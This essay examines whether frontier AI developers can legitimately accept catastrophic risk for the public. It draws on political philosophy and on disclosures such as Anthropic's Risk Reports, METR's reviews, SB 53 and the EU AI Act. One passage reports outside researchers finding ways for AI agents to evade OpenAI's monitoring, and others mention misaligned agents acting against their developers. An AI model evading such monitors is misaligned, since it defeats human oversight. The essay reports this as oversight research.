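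A. John Simmons drew this distinction for governments in *Justification and Legitimacy* (1999). He argued that showing a state does more good than harm may justify having it, but doesn't establish its right to rule any particular person. Similarly, a business can be honest and useful without having a right to bill people who never became its customers.

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls argued that when citizens disagree deeply about religion and morality, their government must decide fundamental matters on terms that it can reasonably expect all of them, as free and equal people, to endorse. "AI will cure diseases" is the right kind of reason by this standard because nearly everyone wants to avoid disease, whereas many reasonable people would reject "Humanity's destiny is to create its successors." But people who accept the same reason can still disagree about how much risk it justifies.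 A sick man of eighty might reasonably accept a 10% risk of catastrophe for a fair chance of a cure, while a healthy woman of twenty might reasonably refuse.

It seems fair to apply Rawls's standard to AI developers, although he was writing about states. A developer may object that it doesn't force anyone to do anything, but people can't opt out of an AI catastrophe, just as citizens can't opt out of a law.

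In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane considered a closer case, asking when bodies such as the World Trade Organization have a right to rule although no world electorate chose them. They argue that such a body must have the continuing consent of democratic states, respect basic human rights, provide benefits that no feasible alternative would, and broadly follow its own rules and professed aims. Outsiders can't check any of this without information, so Buchanan and Keohane add that the body must disclose enough for independent groups to test its claims and dispute whom it should answer to.

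These requirements fit an AI company only loosely, because it doesn't make rules for the world. But the requirement to provide benefits that no alternative would is close to the careful developer's own defence. The requirement to follow one's own rules and aims is harder for Anthropic to meet, because it dropped its best-known promise.

Philip Pettit would not accept good results as an answer. In *Republicanism* (1997) he describes a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The slave is still unfree, because he lives at the master's mercy. Pettit calls this domination, a power to interfere with people at will. On his view, a careful company could dominate the public even while making every decision well. Pettit had in mind power over particular people's choices, and a developer doesn't choose whom its systems might harm. Even so, his argument supports a practical demand that somebody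 who answers to the public be able to tell the developer no, however good the developer's reasons.

### Four conditions from health insurance

Norman Daniels, a philosopher, and James Sabin, a psychiatrist, worked on a similar problem in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments and people disagreed about which refusals were fair. In one long dispute, women with advanced breast cancer wanted high-dose chemotherapy with bone marrow transplants, which many insurers called unproven. Trials later found little or no benefit, so the insurers were right about the treatment, but the women still had a claim to know the reasons for the refusal and to have someone else review it.

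Daniels and Sabin proposed judging the procedure when people can't agree on the principles. Because they designed their four conditions for private companies making decisions about life and death, the conditions carry over to AI developers fairly easily:

1. The company publishes its decisions and the reasons for them. A developer would do this before it trains or starts using a model, while the decision can still change.
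2. The reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant. "If we stop, a less careful company will lead" is relevant to a farmer in Kenya. "If we stop, our revenue will fall" is not, unless the developer can show how its revenue makes her safer.
3. People can challenge a decision, and the company revises it when new evidence or arguments call for that. A developer would have to accept objections from outside, answer them by a deadline and say what it changed.
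4. Somebody makes sure that the company meets the first three conditions. Daniels and Sabin allow voluntary or public regulation here, but a developer that can dismiss its own regulator hasn't got one.

An insurer's members have a contract, and many can change insurers. People who live with the risk from frontier AI have no such contract and cannot escape the risk by switching developers, so the third and fourth conditions matter more here than in medicine. The second condition is the vaguest, because a company can always find fair-minded people who agree with it.

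### What each kind of disclosure offers

| Disclosure | What the public sees | Who picks the outside reviewer | What the developer can keep from the public | Who outside the company can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | Tests, safeguards, risk levels and reasons, every 3 to 6 months | Anthropic, with its Long-Term Benefit Trust's approval | Trade secrets and legal, private or dangerous details | Nobody |
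| METR's team inside Anthropic | METR's own findings | Anthropic | Set categories, such as model architecture | Nobody |
| OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety reports | Test results for major models | The developer | Whatever the law lets it | Nobody |
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new frontier model | The law requires no outside review | Trade secrets and security details | Nobody, but the state can fine |
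| The European Union's AI Act | Mainly summaries | The developer, or the European Commission for its own tests | Most of what it tells the Commission | The Commission, for the European market |
| The White House Accord | No audits yet | The developer | No common standard yet | Nobody |

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's Risk Reports are probably the fullest attempt by any developer to explain itself. The company has to say whether the benefits of its models justify the risks, and to admit when the risks are significant in absolute terms, even if rivals' models add more. The second report, in August 2026, was 186 pages long. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security writer's commentary, notes that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". The company also disclosed a gap in its misuse filters that it had missed for eleven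 months, which a company would leave out if it were only advertising.

According to the same commentary, Anthropic was less sure than before that the risk from automated research was low, because its models had become too good for its best tests to measure. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment. The review may have caught some errors, but an AI model is a poor choice of independent reviewer for an assessment of whether models like it are trustworthy.

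Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) requires outside review of a report only when the report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that readers can't judge its conclusions for themselves. Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable, and its executives, its board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are that heavy. The trust can also ask for a review in other cases. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz points out that the trust had not asked for one for the August report, and says he would at least ask for one next time.

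Anthropic has voluntarily sought reviews, and they have been useful. METR (2026) found that the first report, from February, did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its own staff and, in summarising it, had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since, and it expected Anthropic to change the report. This is the closest the record so far comes to a successful appeal. But METR is an expert organisation that Anthropic had invited, and an ordinary person with the same objection would have had no procedure for raising it.

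METR's reviews of the August report arrived in October and November, 67 and 83 days after publication. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. By October METR had published evaluations of two newer Claude models. A review that late can improve the next report, but it can't affect the decision explained in the report it reviews.

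The second of these reviews shows what a redacted report can leave out. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators and suggested saying "roughly two".

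The public sentence was true but left out a doubt that readers needed to know about. A doubling in the pace of AI progress can make a model count as highly capable, which would trigger compulsory review of a heavily redacted report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

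At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is also an employee, normally make the final decision on each report. At least 200 employees see the full text, and the company says it won't use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. That is a real safeguard against gross deception. But employees who own shares and trustees the public did not choose are poor substitutes for the people at risk.

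### Evaluators inside the company

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. Six researchers got company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Сизов (2026), in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, quotes the terms, under which Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes. Anthropic can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legal advice and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

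METR's most important publication so far did not meet that standard of openness. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The work started in August, so the redactions may reflect older terms. METR could still say what kinds of evidence were missing and state its main conclusions freely.

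According to Lorica's summary of those conclusions in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. Depending on the method, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, and it fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. To judge whether 1.4 or 2.9 is nearer the truth, a reader needs the evidence that Anthropic removed. The public now has a credible second opinion, which is much better than having only the company's, but mostly has to take it on trust.

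Earlier arrangements gave METR less freedom. When it evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and had ten business days to run some tests of its own. METR was not paid, but Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR approved it.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR is too small, some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies, as METR itself discloses, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The October terms, which came a month later, met some of this criticism by giving up the veto. The point about authority still stands, because METR can embarrass Anthropic but can't stop a training run, and it keeps its access only as long as Anthropic allows.

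Another weakness is who pays for the evaluation. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, and that the company itself says pooled or government funding would be better. An experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat provides good evidence for that view (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates when the true figure was 59%. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. AI evaluators do different work, and METR has already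 published conclusions unfavourable to Anthropic, but the experiment suggests that it is unwise to rely on an auditor's character when a fairer way of paying is available.

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to the officials whom regulators place inside large banks. Unlike an AI developer with embedded evaluators, a bank does not choose its examiners and must follow their agency's orders. In 2018 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, barred Wells Fargo from growing until it fixed its internal controls, and kept the restriction in place for seven years. An AI regulator with that power could limit how fast a frontier developer advances.

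### Other developers

OpenAI publishes a system card, a report of safety tests, with its major models, and has also let outsiders examine its models and monitoring. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol before its release in June. In October, one researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research described spending three weeks attacking the system that OpenAI uses to watch its own AI agents. They found several ways for an agent to escape notice, and learned that OpenAI was not monitoring reinforcement learning runs when they started their work. OpenAI has since said that it monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The public can learn more from that exchange than from a system card, because it shows outsiders finding a fault and the company changing its practice.

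When Google DeepMind released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a separate report that measured the model against the danger thresholds in its Frontier Safety Framework. Like OpenAI's system cards, the report mostly covers whether one model is safe enough to release. Neither kind of report includes an argument for staying in the race, so readers can't use them to judge the defence that these companies' leaders give in interviews.

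The best comparison across companies is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the danger that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. All four companies took part, and METR says that, apart from cases noted in the report, none of them removed anything important to its conclusions. A joint exercise makes it harder for one company to look careful merely by publishing more than the rest. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer took part.

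### Disclosure that the law requires

Under SB 53, large developers in California must publish a report with each new frontier model, in which they summarise their assessment of catastrophic risk and state how far outside evaluators took part. If they redact anything, they must describe the kind of information removed and the reason, and keep the full text for five years. They also send the state regular, non-public summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that published a reassuring summary it knew to be wrong could face a penalty. But the maximum is $1 million per violation, or about eight minutes of Anthropic's current revenue.

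European law is stronger. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Most leading developers have also signed a code of practice that commits them to send the European Commission a detailed safety report on each model and, with some exceptions, to have outsiders evaluate it. Meta refused to sign. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which for Anthropic would be about $2 billion.

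This is the only arrangement in the table that lets a public authority say no, but it applies only to the European market, and the law largely exempts research on models not yet on sale. A company could therefore lose its European customers and still train the next model in the United States and use it to speed up its research.

China requires companies to pass a security assessment and register before they offer many kinds of generative AI to the public. The state can refuse, so a version of the fourth condition holds there. But the authorities care a great deal about political content and publish little of their reasoning, so a Chinese citizen worried about loss of control over AI learns less from this process than an American learns from SB 53.

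### The White House Accord's auditors

The six companies that signed the Accord (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, according to Reuters ("Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor", December 2026). The companies will therefore choose their auditors before those standards are set. This may just reflect a rushed timetable, and the auditors can adjust, but it would also help a developer that wanted a lenient auditor.

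The Accord could still matter more than anything else here for the companies that have disclosed least. SpaceX, which owns the former xAI, would have to let auditors examine it. Whether that helps the public depends on details the government could still add, above all whether the auditors publish their findings and whether a company may dismiss an auditor who reaches an unwelcome conclusion.

### What people say about slowing AI

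Polls have fairly consistently found that more people want AI to develop slowly than quickly, although the questions differ a lot.

| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute and YouGov, July 2023 | 1,001 American voters | Slowing down or speeding up AI development | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI that is smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
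| Gallup, April and May 2025 | 3,128 American adults | Keeping rules for safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% keep the rules, 9% go faster |
| Future of Life Institute, September and October 2025 | 2,000 American adults | How to treat superhuman AI | 64% said nobody should build it until it is proven safe and controllable, or ever |

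Gallup's question is the most informative because it mentions a drawback. The AI Policy Institute, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute all campaign on AI risk, and their wording may have favored their side. "Smarter than humans" sounds threatening, and few people would say that something should go ahead before anyone has shown it to be safe. Different wording can change results by much more than random sampling error, which is only about two or three percentage points in polls of this size. All four polls predate the Hugging Face incident, so opinion may have shifted since.

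None of the polls included the question a developer faces, which is whether one company should stop while its competitors carry on. Someone who wants AI to slow down could sensibly answer either way, so the polls don't show that the public wants Anthropic or OpenAI to pause alone.

The polls do refute the suggestion that the public has quietly accepted the race. A developer that says it is taking risks on humanity's behalf has to explain why most of the people polled would rather it went slower. But poll results don't amount to consent, whatever the numbers. The people who answer have seen little of the evidence, spend perhaps a minute on the question, and know that their answers will have no consequences. Even if 60% of them had wanted to go faster, the other 40% would still not have agreed to the danger.

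### People in other countries

Most of the leading AI developers work in the United States, which has only about 4% of the world's people. An AI catastrophe would also affect people in other countries, but they can't vote for Congress or sue under California's disclosure law, and few of them will ever own shares in Anthropic.

Most people abroad do not seem to trust the American government to look after everyone's interests well enough, though a developer might reply that it can. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of more than 28,000 people in 25 countries, a median of 37% trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union and 27% for China. The survey also found that a median of 34% were more concerned than excited about AI, while a median of 16% were more excited than concerned.

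A company can't hold a world referendum, but it could publish a short version of each risk report in the most widely read languages and take objections from any country. It could also give the private version to an international body. The United Nations decided in 2025 to set up a 40-member scientific panel on AI. A panel like that could say whether the redactions give readers a different impression of the risks, without publishing anything secret. Members from countries without a frontier developer would be especially useful, since their countries share the danger but get little of the profit.

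### Secrecy, ignorance and government inaction

Some secrecy is clearly necessary. A report that explained how to get past a model's safeguards against biological weapons would be dangerous, and every outsider who holds confidential material is another target for thieves. METR itself reported two security incidents in August, although it believes the attackers got nothing sensitive. Anthropic's reason for its redactions in November, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", is harder to judge. It is a good reason for secrecy if a faster race is dangerous, but a company trying to protect its lead would say the same thing.

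In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), Dennis Thompson argues that keeping a policy secret can be legitimate if the decision to keep it secret is itself open to public debate. By that standard, a developer could withhold the details of its training methods, but it would have to disclose its rules for what it withholds, who sees the full version and what that reader concluded. American bank examiners' reports are confidential, and the public tolerates that because the readers work for a public agency that can act on them. METR, by contrast, has permission to publish but no power to act. The more a developer redacts, the stronger its duty to show everything to someone with the power to overrule it.

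The second objection is that the public doesn't understand AI well enough to judge. That is often true, but Anthropic has redacted some of the evidence people would need, and OpenAI keeps some in its internal files. A company can't fairly withhold information and then cite the public's ignorance. Ordinary people can also learn. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave, and gave them briefing materials and experts to question. Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans that year to help write rules for a model. No developer seems to have asked a similar group how fast to build AI models, though nothing prevents it.

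A stronger version of this objection is that even well-informed citizens might choose badly, stopping the careful company and leaving the careless ones alone. A developer that fears this can make its case to the public, as anybody else has to. The breast cancer patients were wrong about the transplants, but that didn't entitle the insurers to refuse them in secret.

The objection from government inaction is the most serious. American developers can say that elected politicians know about the danger and have chosen not to impose a speed limit, so critics have no standing to overrule them. This argument has some force inside the United States, because a company that follows the law, and would obey a limit if the government imposed one, is not seizing power from anybody. Buchanan and Keohane also accept that an imperfect body may have a right to act while nothing better exists.

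A government that declines to forbid something has not instructed anyone to do it, and the American government represents only Americans. It can't have weighed evidence that companies kept from it. A developer that lobbied against a limit can hardly cite the absence of one as the public's decision. Where the government has refused to act, the developer has more to do itself, because no regulator will meet the four conditions for it. It can publish its reasons, answer objections and sign a binding contract with an evaluator that it can't dismiss.

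### What an adequate public statement would contain

The statement should be short enough to read in half an hour, and it should come out before the developer begins the training or use that it defends. It would contain:

1. The decision. The developer says which model it means to train or use, when, for what, and how long the decision lasts before it needs a new one.
2. The risk, as a range and in plain numbers. The developer gives the risk if it continues, if it stops alone and if every developer stops. It also gives the share that comes from its own models, and says how far wrong these figures could be.
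3. The evidence that rivals would carry on, including what the developer has offered them and what they answered. If it has offered nothing, it should say so.
4. The options it rejected, such as a three-month trial pause or a 60-day wait before using a new model for research, with an estimate of what each would have cost and achieved.
5. The benefits, and who would get them. The developer's own expected income belongs here, next to the cures.
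6. The best argument against the decision, in the words of someone who believes it. An employee who voted against, or an evaluator who disagreed, would do this better than the communications department.
7. What it has left out. For each redaction the developer gives the type of information and the reason, names someone independent who has read the full text, and prints that person's opinion on whether the missing evidence makes the case weaker.
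8. Who reviewed it. Readers need to know who chose the reviewers and who paid them, how long they had, what they asked for and did not get, and whether the developer could edit their findings.
9. How to object. Anyone in any country should be able to send a challenge. The developer commits to answering the main ones by a fixed date, before the decision takes effect if possible, and to listing what it changed as a result.
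10. Who can say no. The developer names the person or body outside the company that can halt the work, the findings that would lead to a halt, and what would happen if the company ignored the order. If nobody has that power, the statement has to say that too.
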